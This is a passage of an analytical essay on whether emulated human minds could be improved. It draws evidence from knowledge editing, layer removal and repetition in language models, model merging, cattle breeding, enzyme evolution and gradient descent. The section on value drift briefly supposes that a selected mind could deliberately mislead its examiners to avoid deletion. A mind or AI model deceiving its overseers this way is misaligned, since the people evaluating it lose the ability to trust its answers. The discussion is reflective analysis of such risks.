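*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the damage. A weight matrix amplifies some input patterns much more than others. The researchers found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on the patterns it amplifies most. Repeated edits gradually disturb these patterns, even though each edit is small and concerns something else. In tests of up to 20,000 edits, a version of editing that protects these patterns preserved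 much more of the models' general ability.

Results like this need testing by other people. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) introduces a method called MOSE, reports that it preserves general abilities, and tests it on up to 4,000 edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on a harder job, inserting free text instead of short facts, and the edited model scored almost zero on general tasks by 500 edits. Models edited with two other methods scored that low within 100 edits. ManiEdit's own method kept scores close to the original model's at 500 edits, but so far the evidence for it also comes from its inventors.

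Editing is easier if the network's designers store facts separately. *EngramEdit* (2026) edits models that have a separate memory, indexed by short sequences of words. By changing only entries in that memory, it kept more than 96% of a model's general ability after 5,000 edits. This fits Hanson's claim about entangled parts, since the same kind of change does far less harm in a system whose parts are more separate. The brain wasn't designed with such a memory, so an em's owner would probably have to edit entangled parts.

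### Removing layers

Unlike editing a fact, deleting a layer requires no idea of where the network stores information. The damage should be limited because each layer adds to the hidden state, so deleting one removes its contribution and leaves the rest in place. If neighbouring layers make only small adjustments, the next layer receives nearly the same input as before.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of layers that changed the direction of the hidden state least. They removed it, then fine-tuned the model a little to repair the damage. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-2-70B kept roughly its original score until nearly half its layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. Mistral-7B kept its score until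 about 35% of its layers were removed, and models in the Qwen family until about 20%.

Multiple-choice tests understated the damage from removing layers. Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers hurt performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how large the loss could be in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. An intact Llama model solved 79.3% of the GSM8K problems. After they removed layers, it solved 0.9%, and full fine-tuning on similar problems raised that only to 51.5%. A Qwen model fell from 89.4% to 2.1%, then recovered to 65.2%.

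Shrestha and colleagues also removed layers one at a time. Removing some layers made hardly any difference, while removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics or programming but barely affected the model's summaries of articles. Mathematics suffered partly because the models could no longer do sums like (7 + 5) − 6, even when they only had to produce the first token of the answer. In some programming tests, they stopped closing brackets.

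Removing layers does more damage to long chains of reasoning, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its general-knowledge score fell slowly, but its score on a hard mathematics competition was close to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what happens when this model loses just one layer. With two or three layers gone, letting it reason at greater length no longer helped much. A smaller reasoning model missing one layer correctly found that the answer to one problem involved the prime number 17, then repeated the same statement about 17 over and over.

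A damaged network can therefore still score well on an easy test. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests why networks tolerate some damage. Apart from the first and last layers, models can cope with skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, and the computations in the second half of the layers depend very little on one another. Deeper models seem to spread the same kind of work over more layers. The parts of a trained network are thus less entangled than those of the old financial software in Hanson's analogy. But removing a layer that contributes little only reduces the computation a model needs, and none of these experiments made a model noticeably more capable.

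### Running layers twice

Repeating layers sometimes seems to make a model better. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes a search run on two gaming graphics cards. Ng tried all 3,240 ways of running one continuous block of layers a second time in Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. Ng scored each resulting model on a few very hard arithmetic questions, where it had to guess the answer immediately, and on questions about how strongly people would feel various emotions.

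The best configuration in the search repeated layers 45 to 51. Ng applied this change, which altered no weights, to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard of six tests, none of which had been used in the search. The average score rose by 2.61%, to 44.75, which implies a starting score of about 43.6 if the percentage is relative. Scores improved on five of the tests and fell by about 2% on the test of following instructions. Ng had guessed beforehand that early layers translate the input into an abstract form, middle layers reason and late layers translate back, but needed the search to find which seven layers to repeat.

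Ng doesn't say how many of the 3,240 variants were worse than the original. Repeating the very first layers or almost any of the last 20 lowered the arithmetic score, and repeating a single middle layer nearly always made the model worse. Some variants got stuck in loops. One generated a statement that everyone should act like cowboys, followed by pages of laughter.

In a follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng searched much more thoroughly for layers to repeat in the newer Qwen3.5-27B. On the 16 arithmetic questions used in the search, repeating the best single block raised the score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ng then retested 397 of the best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions. Among those that gave the most improvement for their size, the largest gain was about 0.03. Most of the apparent improvement in arithmetic probably came from picking the luckiest of many variants on a short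 test. The gain on emotional questions held up better, at about 0.10, and repeating layer 33 alone produced nearly all of it. This fits poorly with Ng's earlier hypothesis that layers form circuits that help only when repeated whole.

Others have tried the trick, with very mixed results. The anonymous replication *I replicated David Ng's RYS method on consumer AMD GPUs* (2026) repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B. The model's score rose from 0.22 to 0.76 on logical deduction and from 0.48 to 0.64 on GSM8K, with 50 questions in each test. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* tested 667 configurations of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Repeating a single layer improved the combined score in 14 of 35 cases, at best from 1.054 to 1.179. But the search used only 32 questions and did not check the best configurations on a separate set, so the true gain is probably smaller.

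Panuganti (2026), in *CircuitProbe*, provides a better test. Panuganti developed a quick way to predict which layers were worth repeating, and then checked six models on 250 questions in mathematics and reasoning:

| Model | Weights | Before | After repeating a block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% |
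| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% |

The standard error of a score near 50% on 250 questions is about three percentage points, so several of these differences could easily be chance. Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models and harms those with 7 billion weights or more. Ng believed repetition worked best in large models, and had got the leaderboard result with one ten times that size. The two have not tested the same models in the same way, and their disagreement is unresolved.

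The results for Mistral-7B also show that a narrow test can mislead. Repeating a block of three layers picked out by Panuganti's method raised the model's score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, but lowered its score on the 250 questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti tried ten placements, and nine made at least one measure worse.

Controlled academic tests have found even less improvement. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested every possible block in Gemma-2-2B, running it three times. Every version did worse than the original on a common-sense test. Averaging the repeated output with the original hidden state worked better, because it kept the result closer to the later layers' usual input. This raised the common-sense score from 68.75% to 69.53% and the GSM8K score from 25.0% to 26.0%, but both gains are smaller than the reported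 margins of error. Random noise of the same size gave no improvement, so the extra pass may help slightly.

Such changes rarely help, which is unsurprising because training has already adjusted the weights to reduce the model's errors, so most easy improvements of that kind are gone. Repeating a block occasionally works, perhaps because it adds computation, which training could not do by adjusting weights. The training method also matters. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports consistent gains from repeating middle blocks in models whose makers had added layers partway through training.

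### Combining finished models

In November 2023, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face released Goliath-120b, which Ng describes as two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B stitched together. The builder alternated overlapping blocks of layers from the two models. The output of layer 16 in one model went into layer 8 of the other, which had never received anything like it in training. Ng judged the result informally from using the model, without before-and-after scores, and found it decent but no breakthrough. Ng was mostly astonished that it worked at all.

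People also merge models by averaging their corresponding weights. This usually requires models derived from the same original, because two networks trained separately may put the same function in different places. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search to choose how to merge a Japanese language model with two English models specialised in mathematics. The merged model did much better on Japanese maths problems than any of the three did alone.

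That is an improvement without further training, and nobody needed to know how any of the models did mathematics. But ordinary training had already produced these abilities in the separate models. There would be fewer opportunities to do this with emulated minds, because two people's brains don't start as copies of one trained original, so there is no obvious way to match up their cells and average them. Two copies of the same em that had learned different jobs would be more promising.

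Leaderboard scores are also weak evidence that merges and similar edits work. Ng suspected that some competitors were training on the test questions. By early 2026 the top four models on the leaderboard were all descended from Ng's, and the best scored 52.08. The repeated layers had added only about one point to that score, and other people had fine-tuned the models afterward.

### Damage and improvement in brains

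Brains also survive crude changes. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. Many patients can walk and talk afterwards, although they generally have lasting weakness on one side of the body and lose half their field of vision. Yet a small stroke in the wrong place can take away an adult's speech. As with layers, the location of the damage can matter more than the amount. The comparison is loose, because a child's brain keeps learning for years after the operation, while most of the networks above had little or no retraining.

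A brain or network may be this resilient because it has spare capacity, or because other parts can take over from damaged ones. Neither gives any reason to think that an arbitrary change would improve it. Some people doubt Hanson because they think an em that could tolerate a great many experiments might become smarter through some of them, but people have treated brain injuries for a very long time and have very rarely found that the patient became more capable overall.

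Electrical stimulation of the brain comes closest to a deliberate attempt at improving it. Researchers pass a weak current through the scalp while a volunteer practises a task, and some report better memory or faster learning. The effects are usually small and confined to narrow tasks, other researchers have often failed to reproduce them, and nobody has produced a large, lasting rise in general intelligence this way. Similarly, when layers were repeated, gains on a short test tended to shrink or disappear on a broader one.

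The network experiments therefore support a moderate version of Hanson's premise. Most blind changes to a finished system do harm or nothing, but a few bring modest gains, and people can find these without understanding why they work. Hanson expected about the same of tweaks to minds. The experiments are weaker evidence about how far such tweaks could go, because researchers have mostly made coarse changes, such as moving whole layers around, and finer ones might do better.

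## Selecting among copies and random variants

Someone who can't tell in advance which change will improve a system can try many changes and keep the ones that help. Cattle breeders work this way, and it is the obvious method for the owner of an em to try. Selection doesn't require any understanding of the system, but it does require four other things:

1. A supply of variants. At least a few have to be better than what the breeder already has.
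2. A faithful test. The score has to rise and fall with whatever the breeder actually wants.
3. A way to retain gains. The next generation has to inherit what made the winners better.
4. Cheap recovery from failures. Most variants will be no better than the original and some will be much worse, so a bad one mustn't ruin anything the breeder can't replace.

Countries rarely improve their constitutions like this, because there are few variants, a test takes decades, and a failure may cause civil war. Ems meet the third and fourth requirements very well, since a computer can copy a file exactly and restore the old version after a mistake, but the first two are harder to meet.

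### How fast breeding works

Breeders predict the result of a round of selection with the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the improvement in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between animals that comes from genetic effects they reliably pass on. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation.

The heritability of milk yield is about 0.28 for Korean Holsteins in their first milking period, according to *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits*. Suppose a herd averages 9,000 kg of milk a year, and a farmer breeds only from cows that average 10,000. Bulls give no milk, so suppose the farmer can't tell which are good and uses average ones. The parents' average advantage is then 500 kg, and their daughters should give about 0.28 × 500 = 140 kg more than the herd did. The rest of the parents' advantage came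 from things like good feed, luck and combinations of genes that break up in the next generation.

*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average milk yield of American Holsteins rose from 6,309 kg a year in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004, an increase of 79%, or about 1.5% a year. A comparison at the University of Minnesota suggests that selection, not better feed, caused the increase. The university had kept two herds under the same management since 1964 and selected only one of them for milk. The unselected herd's yield stayed the same, while the selected herd's rose with the national average.

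Selection has raised milk yield even though a great many genes each affect it a little. Hanson argued that many small contributions make a system hard to improve, but choosing a good cow changes the frequency of many genes at once. Ma and colleagues estimate that forty years of selection affected about 40% of the Holstein genome.

The yearly rate of progress also depends on how quickly one generation follows another. It is roughly *irσ*/*L*, where *i* is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents score, *r* is the correlation between an animal's score and its true genetic merit, *σ* is the standard deviation of that merit, and *L* is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. A less accurate test can therefore produce faster progress if it lets breeders select parents at a younger age.

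Dairy breeders gave up some accuracy for speed when they began using DNA tests in 2009. Previously, they had waited to see how much milk a bull's daughters gave, so he was usually about five years old before they put him on the market. *After a Decade of Genomic Testing, Are Milk Yields Being Impacted?* (Hutchins and Funes-Leal, 2025) gives a typical reliability of 90–95% for a bull with daughters and 65–75% for a young bull with only a DNA test. Reliability is the square of *r*, so *r* fell from about 0.96 to 0.84. But the average age gap between bulls and their fathers, *L*, fell from about seven years to less than two and a half, so *r*/*L* rose to about two and a half times its earlier value.

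Other generation gaps shortened less, so progress in the whole breed sped up by a smaller factor. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, the average yearly gain in an index of predicted lifetime profit rose from $40.33 in 2005–2010 to $79.20 in 2016–2020. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) found that yearly genetic gains rose by between 33% and 71% in three breeds in France.

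These are all gains in predicted merit, and actual milk yield has grown more slowly. Hutchins and Funes-Leal found that the predicted yield of American bulls' daughters grew by 2.53% a year before DNA testing and 4.26% a year afterward, while the national average yield per cow kept growing by about 1.3% a year. They suggest that the new bulls may suit some farms better than others, and that the farms supplying the data may be unusually productive. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, is more positive, and attributes 67% of the growth in protein yield since 2009 to genetics, compared with 60% over the past 55 years. Still, a breeder who looked only at predicted scores would have greatly overestimated the increase in milk.

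Dairy breeders still have genetic variation to select from. In *Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle*, Cole and Null calculated that a Holstein with the best existing version of every chromosome would have a predicted genetic merit for milk 2.59 times that of the best real animal. But the generation interval, now down to 2.2 years, can't fall much further, and only about seven generations have passed since 2009. An em's owner could select among copies without waiting for them to mature.

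### Enzymes

Chemists use the same approach, called directed evolution, to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things. They make random changes to an enzyme's gene, let microbes produce the variants, test them, and start again from the best. *Directed evolution of hydrocarbon-producing enzymes* notes that this can work without any knowledge of an enzyme's structure or mechanism, as long as chemists can measure the activity they want. According to *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, scientists still can't reliably predict which sequence will perform a given function, so they test libraries of hundreds to millions of variants.

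In the first demonstration, in 1993, Chen and Arnold tested only about 4,000 variants of an enzyme called subtilisin E to make it work in an unnatural environment. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* reports that the helpful changes were mostly in loops on the surface of the protein, not at the site where the reaction happens, so somebody with a little theory might well have looked in the wrong place. The effects of the changes also didn't simply add up when combined.

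Helpful mutations in enzymes can be fairly common. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Potential of an Antibiotic Resistance Enzyme*, at least 3.4% of random mutations improved the resistance one enzyme provides against a particular drug, and other recent studies had found between 1% and 10%. A few mutations helped far more than the rest. The enzyme already had slight activity against the drug but wasn't well adapted to it, which left plenty of room for improvement.

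A brain doing office work inside a computer would also be in very different conditions from those it evolved for. Human brains evolved to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit would apply to an em. This is some reason to expect easy improvements, although a brain can go wrong in many more ways than an enzyme can.

### Random changes to trained networks

Moving or deleting whole layers of a neural network mostly does harm, but smaller random changes do better. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a trained language model and added a small random number to every weight in each copy. They tested all the copies on a task, kept the best 50 or so, and combined their answers to each new question by vote. Given the same amount of computation, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of training a model for a task.

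The share of random changes that helped grew with model size, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and on some tasks most of them helped. The method failed on a very small model and on untrained networks. Variants that got better at one task tended to get worse at others, which wouldn't matter much to someone who needed the model for only one task. Gains also levelled off as the search grew.

Some of the improvement was superficial. On the GSM8K maths problems, the changes to a 3-billion-weight model corrected the format of 19.0% of the answers, which already had the right number but in a form that the marking program rejected. The changes also fixed 12.3% that had been wrong.

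Voting accounts for much of the remaining gain. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got similar ones without changing the weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, kept the copies that scored best, and took a vote among their answers. On a set of harder maths problems, this raised the score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 80.7% for random changes to the weights. Sampling many answers from the original model and taking a vote gave 77.7%. A single model they made by averaging weights scored 62.0%, slightly worse than the original.

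An em's owner could probably get much of this benefit without changing any brain, by asking fifty copies of the em the same question, each after a different morning, and taking the majority answer. Single variants can also be better than the original, though random search seems to find them for some abilities and not others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that tried 300 random changes on each of 18 models and retested the best 20 on new questions. It found variants that were better at school maths in 12 of the models, but found no improvement in any model for three other behaviours.

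### Choosing whom to scan

The safest variants of a human mind are other people, because they already work. If an ability follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With IQ, where a standard deviation is 15 points, those are scores of about 123, 138 and 149. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, and going from 1,000 people to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

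Those figures assume a perfect test. If test scores correlate with job performance at 0.5, the gain is half as large, and the top scorer out of 1,000 performs on average only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect test would find somebody that good among about 12 people. An employer might therefore do better to improve the test than to scan more candidates.

Copying the best performer preserves the whole gain from selection. A cow passes on half her genes and nothing she has learned, but a copy of a lawyer knows all the law that the original knew. Heritability (h²) in the breeder's equation would therefore be 1. However, once all the lawyers are exact copies of the best one, there is no variation left to select from.

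Copies come to differ through experience. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, using the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. This could produce very well-trained emulations, but getting much beyond the best human would probably require changing the brain.

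### Mennen's proposal

In a 2016 piece on whether ems would be safer than other kinds of AI, Alex Mennen proposed changing the brain by artificial evolution. Ems would make copies of themselves, alter each one, select for something like higher general intelligence, and repeat. They wouldn't need to know why any of the changes worked. Mennen thought this could eventually produce an em clever enough to work out how to improve itself deliberately.

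By Mennen's account, Hanson expected little from this because random changes easily damage brains and nobody knows enough to choose better changes. Mennen replied that some people function well after brain damage, and also pointed to the effects of electrical stimulation. Mennen adds that when they talked, Hanson didn't seem very confident that evolutionary methods would fail to raise ems' intelligence significantly, though he thought such gains wouldn't dramatically change em society.

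Hanson had come close to the idea himself in 1994. He wrote that somebody might combine crude changes to ems, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, with "the ability to rerun experiments from identical starting points". He was discussing how ems' values might evolve, not their intelligence. He didn't advocate such experiments, and suspected that nobody would need them because human values already vary so much.

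One reader objected, much as Yudkowsky did, that anybody who could improve ems with an evolutionary algorithm would probably understand intelligence well enough to build an AI from scratch. This seems wrong, because dairy farmers breed better cows without being able to build one, and chemists improve enzymes that they couldn't design. At the opposite extreme, another reader thought the right selection pressures could produce superintelligent ems in a weekend.

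A third person suggested selecting embryos and scanning the people who grew from them, which would create far fewer broken minds. Mennen agreed that the risks would be lower but expected the gains to be smaller too. Somebody else asked why people couldn't try the tweaks on emulated animals first. They probably could, and a failure to improve an emulated monkey would be fairly good evidence against the idea.

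### The cost of finding small gains

Whether a weekend would be enough depends on how many tests the search needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good change makes an em 0.1% more productive, and that an em's measured output in hour-long tests has a standard deviation of 5%. If the owner tests the altered em and the original *n* times each, the standard error of the difference is 5% × √(2/*n*). A gain of 0.1% equals two standard errors when *n* is 20,000.

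Now suppose that only one change in 1,000 helps, and the rest do nothing. If an owner screens 100,000 changes, 100 of them are good. About 50 of those will pass the screen by measuring at least two standard errors better than the original, because a measurement is as likely to come out below the true gain as above it. About 2.3% of the 99,900 useless changes, or nearly 2,300, will also pass by luck, so only about 2% of the changes that pass are real improvements.

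Testing the survivors again removes most of the useless changes. After two more rounds, about a dozen good changes and one useless one remain. The first screening takes two billion hours of testing, and the later rounds add very little to that. Together, the remaining changes improve the system by about 1.2%, if their effects add up.

Two billion hours of testing is about 230,000 years, but a million copies running at a thousand times human speed could finish it in two hours. The computing bill would be about the same either way, because a faster em needs proportionally more hardware. A popular em could justify the expense. If a billion copies adopted the changes, their extra output would make up for the testing in about a week of their own time.

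The owner could also start both versions from the same saved morning and give them the same tasks, so that much of the random variation affects them equally. A correlation of 0.9 between their results would cut the number of tests needed by a factor of ten. Such a high correlation might be hard to achieve, though, because even a small change to the brain could make the two copies behave differently within minutes.

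Testing many changes in the same copy would save even more. Dairy breeders do something similar with natural variation. Cole and Null used 69,200 DNA markers from more than nine million Holsteins, and each animal provides information about all the markers at once. This method suits changes that are mostly harmless, because an em with 500 slightly harmful changes might not function at all.

The search is much easier if some changes have large effects. Detecting a 1% improvement would take only 200 tests per version instead of 20,000. The share of changes that help also matters. If it were 3.4%, as with the antibiotic resistance enzyme, about 44% of the changes that passed the first screening would be real improvements. So if Hanson is right that a mind consists of many parts making small contributions, the search would take many tests but would not be impossible. Researchers could also choose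 changes more cleverly, perhaps with help from a language model. People training neural networks avoid random guessing by calculating which direction to move the weights.

Longer tests are a bigger problem. An hour may be enough to see how quickly an em drafts a contract, but not whether it has good judgement or will stay sane for ten years. Mennen pointed out that ems will evolve very slowly in subjective time unless somebody finds a faster way to evaluate brains than letting them attempt difficult tasks. If each generation needs a one-year test, a hundred generations take a century, however many copies there are. At a thousand times human speed, that century would last about five weeks by the calendar, whereas dairy breeders would need 220 years for a hundred generations. Other ems running at the same speed would still experience a century, which Mennen thought would give them a good chance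 to monitor the process.

### How values could drift

Selection also changes traits that are correlated with the score, even when nobody intends it. While American breeders raised milk yields, their cows became steadily less fertile, and by 2004 a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive than in 1964. Ma and colleagues found evidence that selection for milk had favoured genes that reduced fertility. They add that official genetic evaluations of this kind of fertility began only in 2003.

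Chickens changed even more. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* describes a comparison in which a 2001 type of chicken weighed about 2.67 kg at 42 days, against 0.54 kg for a 1957 type. The extra muscle needs more oxygen and blood, and the heart and lungs of some birds can't supply enough.

Honesty or kindness might decline in ems in the same way. Selecting on a score shifts any correlated trait, on average, by the strength of the selection times the correlation. Suppose kindness has a correlation of −0.2 with test scores among altered ems. Picking the highest scorer of 1,000 would then lower kindness by about 0.65 standard deviations. Ten rounds, each with as much new variation as the first, would lower it by 6.5 standard deviations, which is outside the range of ordinary people.

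Values could shift even if nobody altered a brain. Hanson expected employers to favour copies of capable people who would work for very low wages, so ems who valued life even when it was hard would soon become the most common. He also expected selection to favour ems who saw the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Investors could speed this up by looking for people with the most extreme and pliable values. Shulman worried that competition would also push firms to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values.

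Mennen suggested leaving long gaps between generations to give the improved ems time to work out how to reduce further drift. Another option was to stop when the ems were only a little smarter than humans and ask them to find a safer method. Either plan could fail if a competitor carried on, so Mennen thought that em technology should be heavily regulated or belong to a monopoly.

Shulman described a different safeguard, in which a firm could save an em whose loyalties it had tested thoroughly and regularly replace its working copies with fresh ones before experience changed them. But this protects only against changes after the save. If selection had already altered the saved em's values, every fresh copy would have the altered values too.

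Dairy breeders repaired some of the damage. Fertility began to improve once they had measured it and included it in their goals, and DNA tests had made selection for it more effective. But an em, unlike a cow, could deliberately mislead its examiners. It might well guess what they wanted to hear, and it would have a strong reason to say it if they were going to delete the copies that gave the wrong answers.

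### Failed copies

Shulman expected most experimental changes to leave ems cognitively impaired or mentally ill. In the illustration above, the owner tests each of 100,000 altered versions for 20,000 hours. If one version in a hundred suffered badly throughout, they would suffer for a total of 20 million hours, or about 2,300 years. Stopping each test at the first sign of distress would avoid most of this suffering, but some problems might appear only after months, and a badly damaged em might not be able to report them.

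Some people would regard deleting the failed copies as a loss of memory, since the original em survives, and others would regard it as killing. Shulman thought that groups of ems who accepted deletion would have a large economic advantage, because experimenters need to free the hardware for the next attempt.

Mennen also noticed that ems who chose to run these experiments on their own copies would tend to be people who weren't horrified by creating large numbers of broken minds. Their values would be the starting point for everything that followed.

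## Retraining by gradient descent

Testing a random change to a mind shows only whether the change helped, so the owner of an em might need two billion hours of tests to find a dozen good ones. People who train neural networks have a much better method, called gradient descent. For every weight, they calculate whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the network's error, and by how much. Then they adjust all the weights at once, each in the direction that reduces the error. They can do this without having to guess which way to move a weight or know what it is for.

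### One training step

A network with two weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose it predicts taxi fares by multiplying the length of a trip by one weight, *a*, and multiplying the result by another, *b*. At the start, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 3. One step of training goes like this:

1. Run an example. For a trip of 2 km, the first unit produces 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the second turns this into a predicted fare of 3 × 1 = £3.
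2. Measure the error. The real fare was £5. A common measure squares the difference, which gives (3 − 5)² = 4.
3. Calculate how the error changes with each weight, working backwards from the output. As the prediction rises, the error changes at a rate of 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The prediction is *b* times 1, so the rate for *b* is −4 × 1 = −4. Raising *a* affects the prediction six times as strongly, because the network multiplies it by the 2 km and then by *b*, so the rate for *a* is −4 × 3 × 2 = −24.
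4. Adjust both weights. Multiply each rate by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* becomes 0.74 and *b* becomes 3.04.

The network now predicts a fare of £4.50, and the error has fallen from 4 to 0.25. A second step brings the prediction to £4.89 and the error to about 0.01.

The pair of rates, (−24, −4), is the gradient. Step 3 calculated it by backpropagation, which works out the −4 at the output once and reuses it for every weight further back. For a network of any size, the update is *w* → *w* − *η*∇*E*, where *w* stands for all the weights, ∇*E* for the gradient of the error and *η* for the learning rate. The rates are accurate only near the current weights, so the steps must be small. A learning rate of 0.1 would have given a predicted fare of £19.72 and an error of 217. In practice, engineers average the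 gradient over a batch of examples, take a small step, and repeat this many thousands of times.

Like mechanistic understanding, the gradient predicts what happens when somebody changes a part, but only for tiny changes and only for one result, the error on the examples just used. It doesn't show what a part is for. Even in the taxi network, the weights 0.74 and 3.04 mean nothing separately. Only their product, the price per kilometre, matters, so weights of 1 and 2.5 would predict the same fares as 0.5 and 5. Which pair the network ends up with depends on where training started.

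### What a gradient costs

Someone could also find the gradient by raising one weight slightly, running the network again, noting the change in the error, putting the weight back, and repeating this for every other weight. For a network with a billion weights, this takes a billion runs, plus one for comparison, before the first adjustment. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, each training step takes about four months.

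Backpropagation gets the same information from one run forwards and one pass backwards. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as one run, and typically two or three times as much, however many weights there are. In the survey's timing test on a formula from physical chemistry, probing was slightly quicker than the backwards method when there was one variable. With 50 variables, probing took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, compared with about twice as long for the backwards method.

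Random changes are a poor substitute for gradient descent in a network with many weights. With a billion weights, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the one that reduces the error fastest, so a small random step typically changes the error by only about 1/32,000 as much as an equally long step along the gradient. Half the time, the random step increases the error. Random search worked well on large language models that were already trained, but it failed on untrained ones.

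Backpropagation requires the software to have a record of every operation in the network, and the error must change smoothly as the weights change. It also needs a lot of memory, because the backward pass uses results from the forward pass. According to the survey, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the worst case. Gradient descent only follows the slope of the error from the network's current weights, so it can't add a layer or identify a need for different data.

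### Changing the recipe

People make those larger changes by editing the training recipe. Suppose the makers of the digit network want it to read letters too. They increase the number of outputs from 10 to 36, add pictures of letters to the data, and run the training code again. Nearly every weight may end up different, and nobody needs to know what any of the old ones did.

Programmers treat compiled programs in much the same way. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson observes that they rerun the compiler when they change the source code, instead of editing the old compiled code. He calls code written by other code "code-cubed", and expects it to be badly organised and to rot even faster than code written by people. A programmer commenting on the post agreed that such code rots very fast, and said this is why people regenerate it and very rarely edit it by hand.

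A network's weights are an extreme case of code written by code, so Hanson's analogy between a mind and object code explains quite well why weights are hard to edit. It doesn't follow that networks are hard to improve, because their makers have the source.

The comparison with compiling is imperfect because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer has already written, while much of what a network does comes from its data. Engineers therefore have to test each new network to find out what it does.

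Companies also don't start from scratch for every change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure for the models in ChatGPT. Engineers take a pre-trained base model, fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, and then train it further with rewards. They can later return to the saved base model and train it differently from there.

### Retraining an em

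An em could learn as people do, by reading, practising and making mistakes, even though its builders would not have the full recipe for creating it. A faithful emulation would have to include the changes in synapses that make learning possible, so the builders would have one part of the recipe, the brain's learning rules, at least at the level of cells.

The rules by which a brain grows would still be missing, but they may be fairly short. Lillicrap and Kording note that human DNA can hold at most six billion bits, that much of it is redundant, and that most of our roughly 20,000 genes probably don't encode information specifically for the brain. Six billion bits is 750 megabytes, which is tiny compared with a brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses. But as Hanson pointed out, even a much smaller program can be very hard to work out.

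The owner of an em may not need to recover the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording's view that weights are of little use without it now looks too pessimistic, because companies have released the weights of many language models, and outsiders often improve them. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned other companies' Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the resulting models reasoned better than the versions the original makers had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek needed the weights, the architecture, suitable examples and a way to compute the gradient, but it didn't have to repeat the original training.

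The owner of an em would have the first two. An em is a very long series of calculations, so software might be able to work out how each synapse affects the em's score on some task, then adjust all the synapses together. This would be far more powerful than the trial and error that Hanson seems to envision for mind tweaks.

Retraining an em by gradient descent faces serious obstacles. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, so a tiny change to a synapse often has no effect and occasionally has an abrupt one. Engineers who train artificial networks of pulsing units get around this with smooth approximations, but their networks are much smaller than brains. Memory is also a problem, because if an em updates a hundred trillion synapses a thousand times a second, one second of thought produces 10¹⁷ synapse states that the software would have to store or recompute. Gradients through a long simulation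 can also become useless when tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts.

Nobody knows whether these problems are fatal, since there is no em to try gradient descent on. But this leaves a gap in Hanson's argument. He gives good reasons why people who don't understand a mind couldn't work out useful changes by thought, and why random changes would mostly fail, but these reasons don't rule out gradient descent. Gradient descent would still only adjust the brain the owner already had. Giving an em a substantially different layout would take something closer to the missing recipe.

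### Learning from answers a computer can check

The taxi network learned from examples with the right fare attached. Large language models learn most of what they know in a similar way, by predicting the next token of text that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn without being shown a good solution, as long as there is some way to recognise one.

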